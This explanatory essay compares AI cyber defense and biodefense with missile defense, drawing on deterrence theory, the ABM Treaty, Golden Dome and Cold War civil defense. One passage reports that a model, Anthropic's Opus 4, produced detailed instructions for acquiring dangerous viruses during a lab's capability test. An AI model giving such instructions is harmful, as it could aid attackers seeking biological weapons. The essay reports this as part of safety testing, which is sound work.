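# Do AI cyber defense and biodefense avoid the instability caused by missile defense?

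## What makes a defense stabilizing, and which AI defenses are in question?

Missile defense is the attempt to destroy ballistic missiles in flight. A missile shield protects people and attacks nobody, but the worry was that a country with a good enough shield could attack first and then stop the other side's retaliation. On May 26, 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, in which each promised not to build a shield over its whole territory. Each country thereby left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through, according to the official summary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in June 2002, according to the Atomic Archive's page *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

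States can now use artificial intelligence (AI) to build other kinds of defenses. Some AI systems find and repair flaws in the software that hospitals and power grids use, and others help health agencies detect outbreaks early. Concepts that strategists developed for missiles and armies can help show whether a nuclear-armed rival has reason to fear these systems as it might fear missile interceptors.

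### Stability and deterrence

Strategic stability is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. Governments also use the term more loosely, sometimes to mean peace in general. The narrow sense used here matches the one in the PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a definition that goes back to Edward Warner, an American official at the New START arms control talks.

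Crisis stability depends on how strongly states are tempted to strike first during a crisis. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, Christopher Chyba (2020) gives the example of a missile with several warheads in a vulnerable silo, which weakens crisis stability because an attacker can hope to destroy many warheads with one or two of its own. Arms-race stability depends on how much pressure states feel to build more or different weapons in peacetime. For instance, a state whose rival deploys interceptors has a reason to build extra missiles to get past them.

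Chyba's account of crisis stability also covers mistakes. Leaders may escalate because they act on false information, misread true information, or lose control of their own forces. Stability therefore depends partly on perception, so a defense that could never blunt a nuclear strike might still undermine stability if a rival believed that it could.

Retaliatory capability, also called second-strike capability, means the forces a state could still use after absorbing a first strike. American missile submarines are the usual example because, as far as anyone knows, no rival can reliably find them at sea.

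Deterrence by punishment prevents an attack by threatening unacceptable harm in return, as when a government promises to answer a nuclear strike by destroying the attacker's cities. Deterrence by denial prevents an attack by making it unlikely to succeed, as when troops dig in so well along a border that an invader expects to fail. *Beyond deterrence* (2023) traces both terms to a 1961 book by the political scientist Glenn Snyder. Denial doesn't have to be perfect. According to Nuclear Policy 101 (2025), a teaching resource, the adversary only has to conclude that success would require far greater losses than it could accept.

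Chyba argues that a credible defense can be stabilizing. It can deter by denial, because an attacker who expects to fail may not try. It can also reassure the defender that it need not retaliate immediately, and limit the damage enough that a nuclear response would seem disproportionate. But Chyba considers a defense destabilizing if it substantially reduces a rival's ability to punish a first strike, even if the defender never intended that effect.

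The same defense can be stabilizing against one rival and destabilizing against another. Chyba's example is American missile defense, which might help deter North Korea, which had very few intercontinental missiles in 2020. China could see the same interceptors as a way to stop the few Chinese missiles that survived an American first strike. So whether a defense is stabilizing depends on who the rival is and what that rival relies on.

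### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make another state less secure. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts this with life inside a country, where a householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less secure. States rarely have such an option. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid another country's coast or cut off its trade, so Germany had reason to worry whatever Britain intended.

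Jervis argues that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. One is whether offense or defense has the advantage, which he splits into a question about money and a question about timing. The money question is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset a dollar that its rival spends on forces for attack. If it can spend less, it can restore its security with a smaller build-up than the one that worried it, and the rival's next reply will be smaller again. For example, if each reply is half the size of the one before, an initial build-up of 100 units draws replies of 50, 25 and so on, and the total levels off at 200. If each reply has to be larger than the last, the race has no such limit.

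The timing question is whether a state, with the forces it already has, does better by striking first or by absorbing the other side's strike. If striking first has the advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted. The timing question therefore mostly affects crisis stability, while the money question mostly affects arms-race stability.

Jervis's other variable is distinguishability, meaning how easily an outsider can tell a defensive capability from an offensive one. A fortress, for example, cannot advance into another country, and Russia's unusual railroad gauge obstructed foreign trains without threatening anyone. When states can protect themselves with defenses like these, peaceful governments can recognize one another, and an aggressor gives warning by acquiring offensive weapons. Jervis puts more weight on this variable than on the first because an advantage for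 the defense only softens the security dilemma, whereas a clear difference between offensive and defensive postures "comes close to abolishing it."

It is often hard to tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover the battlefield, although such missiles seem defensive because they have to wait for enemy planes to come to them. Aggressors need protection too. Hitler, for example, built forts. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga joked that how a weapon is classified depends on "which end of it you are looking at." Jervis agrees that there is no clear line, but argues that observers can often still tell whether a weapon is more useful for attack or for defense.

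Combining the two variables gives four situations. The nuclear examples in the table are Jervis's own.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Outsiders cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Example: both sides rely on vulnerable missiles and aim them at each other's missiles. | A security dilemma, but a milder one. Example: both sides rely on land-based missiles that are hard to destroy. |
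| **Outsiders can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines, and submarine hunting works very well. | Doubly stable. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines, and submarine hunting works poorly. |

In the doubly dangerous situation, peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and have the same reason to use them early. According to Jervis, Europe before 1914 closely resembled this situation, though he admits that his theory does not easily explain how the powers got through several earlier crises without war. He thinks most of history belongs in the milder situation at the top right, because armies that could advance stood behind fortifications that made advancing difficult, so an increase in one side's strength added more to its own security than it took from the other's.

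The situation at the bottom left contains a trap that matters for any defensive programme. States there can choose purely protective forces, but they strongly want something better than mutual fear. A government that knows it would never exploit the safety of its own cities is likely to assume that its rival knows this too, and so to see no harm in learning to hunt the rival's submarines.

States' beliefs about their weapons can move them from one cell of the table to another. Trenches and machine guns gave the defense an overwhelming advantage in 1914, but leaders expected a short war that the attacker would win, so they hurried to strike. Jervis argues that Europe would have been doubly stable if leaders had understood their own weapons. This is slightly at odds with his remark elsewhere in the article that, for most of the decades before the war, nobody could have separated offensive from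 defensive arms in Europe, which suggests that weapons are hard to classify even in hindsight.

Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". No state can stop a large nuclear attack, so each state's safety depends on being able to retaliate. Jervis counts hardened missile sites and warning systems as purely defensive because they protect that ability without making a first strike easier. He counts the protection of cities as mostly offensive, along with highly accurate warheads, because a state that could protect its own population while its rival's stayed exposed would be freer to use force to change the status quo.

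### Active and passive defense

Active defense stops an attack or an attacker, as a missile interceptor does. Passive defense makes the target harder to hurt or quicker to recover, without stopping the attack itself. Examples include concrete around a missile silo, vaccination, and backups of a hospital's records.

Passive missile defenses were not reliably safer than active ones. Jervis classes both passive and active defenses of cities as offensive. Some arms controllers cared more about what a defense protected than about how it worked. They opposed interceptors around cities but favored them around missile fields, because those protected the ability to retaliate.

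Active defense of computer networks can mean ejecting an intruder from the defender's own network, or entering the attacker's machines to disable them. Jervis's test for a purely defensive weapon is that it can keep the enemy out but cannot enter the enemy's land. If "land" is read as "network", ejecting an intruder passes this test and entering the attacker's machines fails it. Chyba similarly judges that better cyber defense would typically be stabilizing, but that some "active" forms could escalate a conflict, depending on how an adversary interprets them.

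Most biodefense is passive, since it works through immunity, treatment and recovery. Screening DNA orders comes closer to active defense because it stops a would-be attacker from obtaining the material, but it does so without entering anyone else's territory.

### What the AI systems do

Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, define defensive AI applications as systems that people design or use to protect against threats, detect them and respond to them. Use matters as well as design because, in their view, most AI technology is not inherently offensive or defensive. They add that defensive applications make societies safer, but they deliberately treat society as a single party instead of using the traditional analysis of two opponents. So a system could meet their definition and still leave one state less secure.

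Corsi and his co-authors also argue that offensive uses of AI are often easier to develop, since exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. Even combined with AI's lack of a built-in orientation toward offense or defense, this argument isn't enough to place AI as a whole in Jervis's doubly dangerous situation. It rests on general reasoning, with fake video and audio as its main illustration. Corsi and his co-authors also say that one system can favor offense in one field and defense in another, so each activity has to be classified separately.

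Stability also depends on how much rivals can see of each other's capabilities. Chyba points out that even a minimally credible missile defense requires tests that a major rival can watch. Advances in cyber weapons, or in AI that governments hold privately, may stay unknown until someone uses them, and perhaps even afterward. States that cannot see what a rival has are more likely to plan for the worst case.

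AI cyber defense begins with finding vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that an attacker can exploit. An AI system reads the code, or runs it with unusual inputs until something breaks. It can then write a patch to fix the flaw and check that the software still works. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) reports that the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest organized by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, showed that AI systems could detect and patch vulnerabilities automatically. A patch doesn't protect a machine until the machine's owner installs it. During the patch gap, the time between the discovery of a vulnerability and the installation of its patch, anyone who knows of the flaw could use it to break in.

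To detect intruders, a model learns what normal activity looks like on a network and flags departures from it. Banks already use such models to catch fraudulent payments within milliseconds. Nouri wants power grids to use them too, since a model trained on the usual readings could detect hidden code running at a substation before any equipment failed.

Defenders can respond to intruders by isolating an infected machine, closing a stolen account or restoring clean copies of files. Nouri favors systems that would contain a threat before human operators know of it. These systems are attractive because they act quickly, but that also means no person judges the response before it happens. Writing about new technologies generally, Chyba warns that complex systems whose parts interact too fast for people to intervene are especially prone to serious failures.

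AI biodefense is less like military work. To detect outbreaks, software searches clinic reports, laboratory results or sewage data for patterns that suggest an unusual disease, so health agencies can act sooner. Chyba judges that better disease surveillance and response "would seem to be purely stabilizing," a stronger claim than he makes for cyber defense.

DNA orders are screened at the companies and automated laboratories that make genetic material on request. Nouri proposes putting a model inside the production process to compare every requested sequence with a regularly updated database of pathogen fragments. The model would halt production if it found toxin genes or suspicious combinations.

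Medical countermeasures are vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests that protect people against a particular disease or group of diseases. AI can help design them by predicting how biological molecules fold and bind. Corsi et al. cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, as a narrow tool with great depth. That depth can help researchers find new treatments, but it could also help someone design harmful agents.

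Threat characterization is biodefense research that helps prepare defenses against a weapon agent by studying what the agent could do. An AI model might estimate, for example, whether a certain change to a virus would let it escape an existing vaccine. Laboratories that build AI similarly test how far their own models could help an attacker. Nouri reports that in these tests Anthropic's Opus 4, a model from 2025, produced detailed instructions for acquiring dangerous viruses. Anthropic could use that result to strengthen its safeguards, but the instructions would have been just as useful to an attacker.

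## Why was missile defense judged destabilizing, and was that judgment right?

The objection to missile defense starts from the fact that it can stop a retaliation more easily than a full attack. A country that attacks first can launch everything it has, but a country that retaliates may already have lost most of its missiles to a first strike by the defended country.

### An invented example

Suppose country B has 300 nuclear warheads and country A could destroy all but 30 of them in a first strike. A also has 40 interceptors, each of which hits its target half the time. A fires two at each incoming warhead, so it can engage 20 warheads. Both interceptors miss a quarter of the time (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), so A stops 15 of the 20 on average.

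| | Warheads B launches | Warheads that land without the shield | Warheads that land with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B retaliates after A's first strike** | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| **B fires first** | 300 | 300 | 285 |

A's shield would stop only 5 percent of a first strike by B, but it would halve B's retaliation if A struck first. Because the shield helps A much more when A attacks first, B has reason to worry even if A built it purely out of fear.

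The shield also makes waiting worse for B. By firing first instead of retaliating, B lands ten times as many warheads without the shield (300 against 30) and 19 times as many with it (285 against 15). In a crisis, B therefore has more reason to launch early, and A has more reason to expect that B will.

In peacetime, B will want to restore its ability to retaliate. To land 30 warheads again, it needs 45 to survive A's first strike. If A can still destroy nine in ten, B must own 450 warheads instead of 300. B would be adding 150 warheads in response to 40 interceptors, and A will probably see the added warheads as a new threat. B could instead hide or protect its missiles better, so that 45 of the original 300 warheads survive. This would alarm A less, because it doesn't strengthen B's first strike.

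The example leaves out decoys. If B's 30 surviving warheads travel with 120 balloons that A cannot tell from warheads, only about four of A's 20 engagements will be against real warheads, and A will stop about three. The example also assumes that the two interceptors in each engagement hit or miss independently. They might instead rely on the same faulty radar reading and miss together. If they always hit or miss together, the second interceptor adds nothing, and A stops 10 warheads instead of 15.

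Both omissions make the shield look better than it would be. But B's planners don't know how well A's radars can pick out decoys, so they may still plan for a shield that good. The example also doesn't settle whether A would ever take the gamble. Fifteen nuclear explosions over cities could kill millions of people, and much of the dispute over missile defense is about whether any government would accept 15 to avoid a possible 30.

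### From McNamara's speech to the ABM Treaty

Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, made the arms-race part of this argument famous on September 18, 1967. *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967) uses "assured destruction" to mean the ability to inflict unacceptable damage on an attacker even after absorbing a surprise first strike. A "first-strike capability" is the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces by striking first. McNamara saw no prospect of the Soviet Union acquiring one. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons, and he estimated that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Even if four-fifths of the weapons failed to arrive, the rest could still do that much damage.

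McNamara nevertheless thought that security required planning for the worst plausible case, and he expected the Soviet Union to react similarly. He argued that if the United States built a heavy ABM system, Soviet leaders would have a strong motive to add enough offensive weapons to cancel the advantage. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon" (U.S. Department of Defense, *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment*, 1967).

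In the same speech, McNamara announced that the United States would build a smaller shield against China. He was under pressure to build something. His draft memorandum to President Johnson, *Production and Deployment of the Nike-X*, had listed the developments forcing a decision, including the start of a Soviet ABM system around Moscow. According to Time's *The Missing Card*, critics attacked the "thin" shield both for doing far too little and for doing much too much.

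The best evidence for McNamara's theory comes from his own department. *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense* (Sankaran, 2025) describes how American planners in the 1960s prepared for a "greater than expected" Soviet shield, one better than even the high-end estimates of American intelligence. John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, testified in 1968 that the United States had acquired missiles with several independently aimed warheads to stay ahead of whatever the Soviets might do. The Pentagon had decided that the ability to destroy 20 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of Soviet industry was enough to deter an attack. By the late 1960s, to overcome a shield that mostly did not exist, it had built an arsenal that could destroy 50 percent of the population and 80 percent of the industry.

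Soviet leaders at first found the American position perverse. Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, is famous for replying that defense is moral and offense immoral. *The Moral Necessity of Missile Defense* (Robbins 2001) places the remark at the June 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, three months before McNamara's speech. The American summary of that summit doesn't include the words. In *Discussion of ABMs and Strategic Arms Limitations at Glassboro* (Read), Kosygin blames world tension on offensive weapons and says he is still shocked by an earlier McNamara speech, which had called offensive weapons cheaper than defensive ones.

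Kosygin had certainly made a moral objection of this kind in London that February, when he asked British ministers what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way." The U.S. Department of State's *British Discussions with the Soviets on ABMs* (1967) also records that he accepted that one side's defenses stimulated the other to build new offensive weapons, but thought that if every country perfected its defenses, nuclear war would become impossible. He predicted that money saved on ABM systems would go into offensive ones. In public he conceded less, telling a London news conference that defensive systems "cannot be considered as the cause of arms races," according to Anderson's *Russians Agree to Missile Talks* (1967).

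The Foreign Service Journal (2020) suggests that the Soviet leaders were baffled because generals controlled nuclear doctrine, so the party leadership had probably never heard a detailed account of how offense and defense affect each other. McNamara gave a simple version in a later interview held by the National Security Archive. If a country decides it needs 1,000 missiles to retaliate and its rival builds a shield, 1,000 is no longer enough. Neither side could therefore accept a limit on its missiles unless the other accepted a limit on its defenses. McNamara said that the Soviets eventually agreed, and that this led to the ABM Treaty and the Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty.

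The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two missile defense sites each, one around the capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with up to 100 interceptors per site. A protocol signed in 1974 cut this to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its defense of Moscow. The United States chose to defend a missile field in North Dakota but shut down the interceptors there in 1976.

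The *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) from Henry Kissinger's office predicted that critics of the treaty would say it left the United States with a worthless defense of its missiles and a useless defense of Washington, while the agreements did nothing to reduce the Soviet offensive threat. Critics would also say that Moscow's interceptors gave the Soviets some defense against the smaller forces of China, Britain and France. So even a defense that both superpowers considered harmless to each other could matter to a third country.

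### Why missile silos and not cities?

The treaty's allowance for defending missile fields follows from the same arithmetic. Suppose B also puts 40 interceptors around its missile silos. If each of A's warheads would have destroyed one single-warhead missile, B's interceptors save 15 missiles, and 45 survive instead of 30. A's shield then stops 15 of those and 30 land, the same number as if neither country had built defenses. B has restored its ability to retaliate without adding offensive weapons. A also has no new reason to strike, because interceptors around B's silos cannot protect B's cities from A's retaliation.

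Silos are also easier to defend than cities. A silo defense only has to save enough missiles to retaliate with, while a city defense has to stop nearly every warhead, since a single one can destroy the city.

The distinction depends on interceptors having a short range, so that those around a remote missile field cannot also protect distant cities. The 44 interceptors the United States keeps in Alaska and California hit warheads in space and can cover the whole continent, according to the Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed*. A rival cannot tell from the location of such interceptors whether they protect missiles or people.

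### Could a good enough shield escape the problem?

In *The Case for Missile Defense* (1969), Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute, rejected McNamara's reasoning. He thought a government should care more about keeping its own citizens alive than about being able to kill the other side's. He later popularized the acronym MAD, for "mutual assured destruction," as an insult. In the interview held by the National Security Archive, McNamara replied that the idea was "not mad" but "logical."

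Ronald Reagan made the moral argument for missile defense in March 1983 by asking whether it would be better to save lives than to avenge them. His proposal for research into a defense that could make nuclear missiles obsolete became the Strategic Defense Initiative. He also admitted that a country with both defensive and offensive weapons could appear to be preparing for aggression. The Clinton administration ended the project after ten years and $30 billion in spending, according to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026).

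In a 1985 speech, Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to Reagan, set conditions for deploying such a system. The defense had to be able to survive an attack on itself, since otherwise it would be a tempting first target. Adding defenses also had to cost the United States less than it would cost the Soviet Union to add the weapons to overcome them. This comparison, called the cost-exchange ratio, applies Jervis's money question to missiles.

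A shield can fail Nitze's cost test against a full attack but pass it against a retaliation weakened by the defender's own first strike, which is the case that worries the rival. In the invented example, A spends 40 interceptors to stop 15 warheads. If B fires first, A breaks even only when an interceptor costs about three-eighths as much as a warhead and its share of a missile. But if A strikes first and destroys nine warheads in ten, B has to buy ten warheads to get one more that survives. An interceptor could then cost nearly four times as much as a warhead and its share of a missile, and A would still break even, leaving aside the weapons A uses in its own attack.

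Nitze's conditions rest on the assumption that a defense that met them would be worth having. Charles Glaser, a political scientist, questioned this in *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad* (1984). He concluded that if both superpowers had extremely effective defenses, they might be less safe than with none.

Glaser's main reason was that a world with perfect defenses would be sensitive to small changes. When each side can land a thousand warheads in retaliation, it makes little difference if one side finds a way to land or stop 15 more. But if both shields are perfect, the first country to get 15 warheads through can threaten its rival without facing the same threat. Each side would therefore have to treat any sign of the other's progress as an emergency. Glaser also thought that removing the fear of nuclear retaliation could make large conventional wars more likely.

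Glaser's argument weakens Kosygin's hope that perfect defenses would bring peace, since they would have to stay perfect while both sides looked for ways around them. The argument does not show that every defense is bad, because even an imperfect shield could benefit a country facing only a few missiles, or one launched by mistake.

### The case for missile defense in 2026

Recent supporters of missile defense have focused on small attacks. In *Strategic Stability in a Three-Nuclear-Peer World*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) worries that an enemy might fire a few missiles at the United States or an American ally and expect Washington to back down. If the United States had a credible shield, the enemy would have to fire many more missiles to get the same effect. That would invite a massive response, so the enemy might decide not to fire at all.

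The invented example supports him here. Suppose B wants to frighten A by landing four warheads. It would need to fire only four without the shield, but with the shield only one in four gets through, so B has to fire 16, and A is much less likely to treat 16 as a limited warning. So the 40 interceptors that weaken B's retaliation also make a small nuclear attack by B less attractive.

Peters concludes that missile defense is stabilizing by definition. If stability means that neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first, then a defense that makes an enemy's strike less effective must increase it. This reasoning leaves out the shield's effect on its owner's incentive to strike first, and the rival's fear that it must fire before it loses its weapons.

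He answers the point about the owner with history. In his view, the United States could have carried out a successful first strike on the Soviet Union during the first 15 years of the Cold War, and it chose not to. It also didn't attack China in the early 1960s to prevent it from getting nuclear weapons. This is a fair reply to the claim that an advantage leads straight to war, but it is less reassuring to a rival, which has to plan for future American presidents whose restraint it cannot verify. A rival that fears attack can also start a war by launching early, even if the stronger side never meant to strike.

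Peters's most original argument is that mutual vulnerability, in which each side leaves itself exposed to the other's retaliation, was designed for two rivals, but the United States now faces both Russia and China. Two of the three could together destroy enough of the third's forces for a first strike to succeed, even if neither could alone. Peters therefore thinks that stability among three powers depends on each having a secure retaliatory capability, and that the United States will probably need homeland missile defenses to have one.

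This is a good reason to protect missiles, submarines and command posts, but a weaker one to build a shield over cities, which does nothing to help retaliatory forces survive. Peters acknowledges that a country with both a secure retaliatory capability and the means to win by striking first may look highly threatening to the other two powers. He suggests that stability among three powers may require political steps as well as the right weapons.

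### What happened after the United States left the treaty?

The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 is a test of McNamara's argument. If he was right, Russia and China should have responded by building weapons to get past American defenses. Peters says that the withdrawal did not trigger an arms race, and that history does not support the claim that homeland missile defenses do so.

Peters has a good case on the number of warheads, as far as Russia is concerned. In 2010, eight years after the withdrawal, the United States and Russia signed New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. In the treaty, they recognized that offensive and defensive arms affect each other, but it didn't stop the United States from building interceptors. Its limits expired in February 2026.

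The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty may, however, have influenced which types of weapon Russia built. In 2018 President Putin announced new delivery systems, including a maneuvering glider and a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and called them a direct response to the withdrawal. *The Golden Dome Proposal is Destabilizing and Dangerous* (Lamb and Grego, 2026) argues that the withdrawal and the American deployments that followed gave Russia and China a powerful incentive to speed up work on such weapons. Putin's claim isn't proof, since it suited him to present Russia as reacting to American provocation, but the weapons themselves are some evidence that the withdrawal mattered. Ordinary ballistic missiles would be enough to destroy an undefended country, so it is hard to see why Russia would want these unusual weapons unless it expected to face better defenses.

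China is a harder case than Russia. It had far fewer long-range missiles in 2002, so it had more to fear from a small number of interceptors. But the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military estimated its stockpile in the low 200s of warheads as late as 2020, and above 600 by the middle of 2024. Because this growth came almost two decades later, it probably had other causes as well. Peters thinks China and other rivals want nuclear forces for fighting wars as well as for deterring attack. China may also want to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan, or may be able to afford more than it could in 2002.

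The delay does not rule out a reaction to missile defense. After 2002 China put more missiles on trucks and submarines, which is the less alarming of country B's two options. Chinese officials also objected strongly in 2016 when the United States decided to place a missile-defense system in South Korea. Peters suspects that Russian and Chinese complaints are partly for show, since both countries are building air and missile defenses themselves. That may be true, but it doesn't explain their spending on new weapons.

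American promises did little to calm Russia and China. Sankaran lists official documents in which the Obama, Trump and Biden administrations said that homeland defenses were meant for countries like North Korea, and that the United States would rely on deterrence against Russia and China. Over the same period, the technology improved well beyond what a defense against countries like North Korea seemed to require. Greg Thielmann, a former State Department official, recalled that American officials ridiculed Russian fears that a ship-based interceptor called the SM-3 could stop intercontinental missiles. The Pentagon later tested the SM-3 against that kind of target, and the test succeeded in November 2020. The navy was also installing a radar almost 100 times as sensitive as the one it replaced, and Sankaran expected that as many as 50 ships might eventually be able to take part in missile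 defense.

A Russian planner who believed the earlier assurances would have misjudged what the interceptor could do. Sankaran doubts that the United States would have tolerated a similar programme in Russia or China, and the American reaction to the Soviet shield of the 1960s suggests he is right.

Glaser's later work, *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, helps with the question of blame. It separates dangerous arms races from others by asking whether building weapons is a state's best way to be secure. By this standard, Russia could be acting sensibly if it built new weapons to keep its retaliation credible, and the United States could have acted sensibly in defending itself against North Korea. Both could still end up facing more dangerous arsenals.

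The record since 2002 supports a modest version of McNamara's claim. American defenses probably changed which weapons Russia built and may have contributed to China's expansion, but they did not set off a race in total numbers of weapons. The claim about crises has had no comparable test, because no nuclear power has yet faced a crisis in which missile defenses threatened to block its retaliation. That claim rests on reasoning like the invented example and on evidence that military planners prepare for the worst case.

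### Golden Dome

The United States withdrew most of its earlier reassurance in January 2025, when President Trump ordered the system now known as Golden Dome. Lamb and Grego say it is meant to protect the United States, its allies and its deployed forces from missiles, aircraft and drones launched by any adversary, including Russia and China. Trump's order also calls for ways to defeat missiles before launch. Reason reports that Senator Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, called the explicit aim of countering Russian and Chinese strategic forces a major shift in American policy. Russia and China warned in a joint statement in May 2025 that the project could provoke a regional and global arms race.

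The largest new element is a layer of interceptors in orbit. They would hit a missile during its boost phase, the first few minutes of flight, before it can release warheads and decoys, which would avoid the decoy problem in the invented example. But the interceptors would be moving around the Earth, so only a few would be close enough to reach any given launch. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites an American Physical Society estimate that stopping a single modern solid-fuel missile could require at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit. Wilkins multiplies this by the roughly 750 long-range missiles of Russia and China to get 1.2 million interceptors. That total is too high unless the two countries launched every missile at once from the same area, because interceptors over different regions could be used against different launches. Even so, a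 rival could add missiles far more cheaply than the United States could add interceptors to match them.

In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that a system like the one in Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon's figure was $185 billion. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that the orbiting interceptors made up about 60 percent of the CBO's total. The CBO priced a hypothetical design because the Pentagon had published too little about its own. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, said the CBO was "not estimating what I'm building." He also told lawmakers that the United States would not produce the orbiting interceptors if it could not make them affordably.

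Congress had approved only about $24.4 billion by then, according to *Trump's 'Golden Dome' missile defense system estimated to cost a whopping $1.2T* (Hernandez, 2026). So the eventual size of Golden Dome is very uncertain, and its completion date has moved to 2035.

The Atlantic Council argues that the United States needs better defenses because even a moderate attack would overwhelm its 44 existing interceptors. It also quotes the CBO's finding that the $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large Russian or Chinese attack. Supporters can reply that it does not have to, since it might still stop a small one. But a Russian or Chinese planner would probably conclude that a system that fails against a large attack could still work against the few missiles that survive an American first strike.

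Lamb and Grego think that Golden Dome will be both ineffective and dangerous. They argue that rivals respond to what a defense might become as well as what it can do now, and that a budget in the hundreds of billions of dollars gives rivals reason to expect a strong one. They predict more warheads on Russian missiles and more weapons that can evade interceptors or attack satellites. They also warn that boost-phase defense would make crises faster and more automated, since the defender has only minutes to identify a launch and respond.

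Peters sees little evidence that Russia or China will speed up their deployments because of Golden Dome. He points out that both were adding missiles before Trump announced it, and that money spent on defeating it cannot also replace Russia's losses in Ukraine or fund a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. But governments can raise military spending overall, and adding warheads to existing missiles costs much less than building new ones. The earlier build-ups do, however, make it hard to tell how much of any future increase Golden Dome caused.

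### Five questions to ask about a defense

The arguments above about missile defense suggest five questions for judging whether another kind of defense threatens a nuclear-armed rival. No participant in the debate proposed this exact list.

1. **Does the defense blunt a weapon the rival relies on for deterrence?** A shield over a whole country does, because the rival's safety depends on its missiles getting through. Interceptors that can protect only missile silos do not. The answer also depends on the rival, since 40 interceptors matter much more to a country with 30 surviving warheads than to one with 1,000.

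2. **Does it work better against a weakened retaliation than against a first strike?** Interceptors do, because a large attack uses them up. Suppose instead that A could stop half of any attack, whatever its size. B would land 150 warheads by firing first and 15 by retaliating, the same ratio of ten to one as with no shield. B would still have lost half its retaliation, but it would have no additional reason to hurry.

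3. **Is its protection exclusive to its owner?** City defenses worried Jervis because only their owner's people would be safe. Reagan later offered to share missile defense with the Soviet Union, which shows that he saw the difficulty. Glaser's argument implies that sharing would not remove the danger completely, since either country might still find a way through the other's shield.

4. **Can its parts be used to attack?** An interceptor that can hit a warhead in space can also hit a satellite. In 2008 the United States used an SM-3 to destroy one of its own failing satellites. Rivals have to consider what equipment can do as well as what its owner built it for.

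5. **Can a rival see its limits and trust them to last?** Russia could count American interceptors and watch the tests. It could not know how much better the radars and missiles would become, and American assurances about the SM-3 turned out to be unreliable. The ABM Treaty gave the Soviet Union limits that it could monitor, until the United States used its right to withdraw.

A defense is more worrying if the answer to any of the first four questions is yes, or if the answer to the last is no. But if a defense does not affect the rival's ability to retaliate, it hardly matters how well it would work after a first strike. Equipment that can attack is worrying whatever the other answers are, because the rival has to fear the attack itself. Doubts about a defense's limits can also make a harmless system look dangerous.

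## Did protecting civilians alarm rivals during the Cold War?

Civil defense means protecting a population with shelters, evacuation plans, and stocks of food and medicine. Some missile interceptors can also destroy satellites, but shelters cannot, so civil defense is a closer precedent than missile defense for protecting hospitals and public health. A rival might still object to civil defense, because a threat to kill tens of millions of people in retaliation deters less if most of them would survive.

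### Soviet shelters and the argument in Washington

The Soviet military expanded its nationwide civil defense programme from the late 1960s. In the 1970s, some Americans concluded that Soviet leaders thought they could survive a nuclear war. T. K. Jones, a Boeing engineer who had advised American arms control negotiators, argued that the Soviet leaders might be right. He thought that if their government evacuated the cities and buried factory machinery under earth, most of the population would live and industry would recover within a few years.

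In his 1977 Commentary article "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War," the Harvard historian Richard Pipes argued that Soviet strategists had never accepted mutual deterrence and were preparing to win a nuclear war. He counted civil defense among the preparations.

The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) estimated that the Soviet Union had more than 15,000 blast-resistant shelters, which could hold 10 to 20 million people depending on how tightly people were packed. That was roughly 10 to 20 percent of the people in cities of over 100,000. The report projected that the share would reach 15 to 30 percent by 1985, but that the number of people without a place would also rise because the cities were growing so fast. Leaders were much better protected, since hardened command posts probably had room for nearly all of some 110,000 officials and civil defense staff.

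Most other city dwellers would have to leave. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by the congressional Office of Technology Assessment, Soviet planners reportedly assigned each evacuee to a collective farm and gave farmers lists of the people they would receive. CIA analysts thought that evacuating most of the urban population would take two or three days, or up to a week in the largest cities. They then simulated an American retaliation after a Soviet first strike.

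| Time the Soviet Union has to prepare | Soviet casualties | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours or less | Well over 100 million | More than half of the casualties |
| Two or three days | Lower by more than 50 percent | Lower by more than 50 percent |
| A week or more | Low tens of millions | About half of the casualties |

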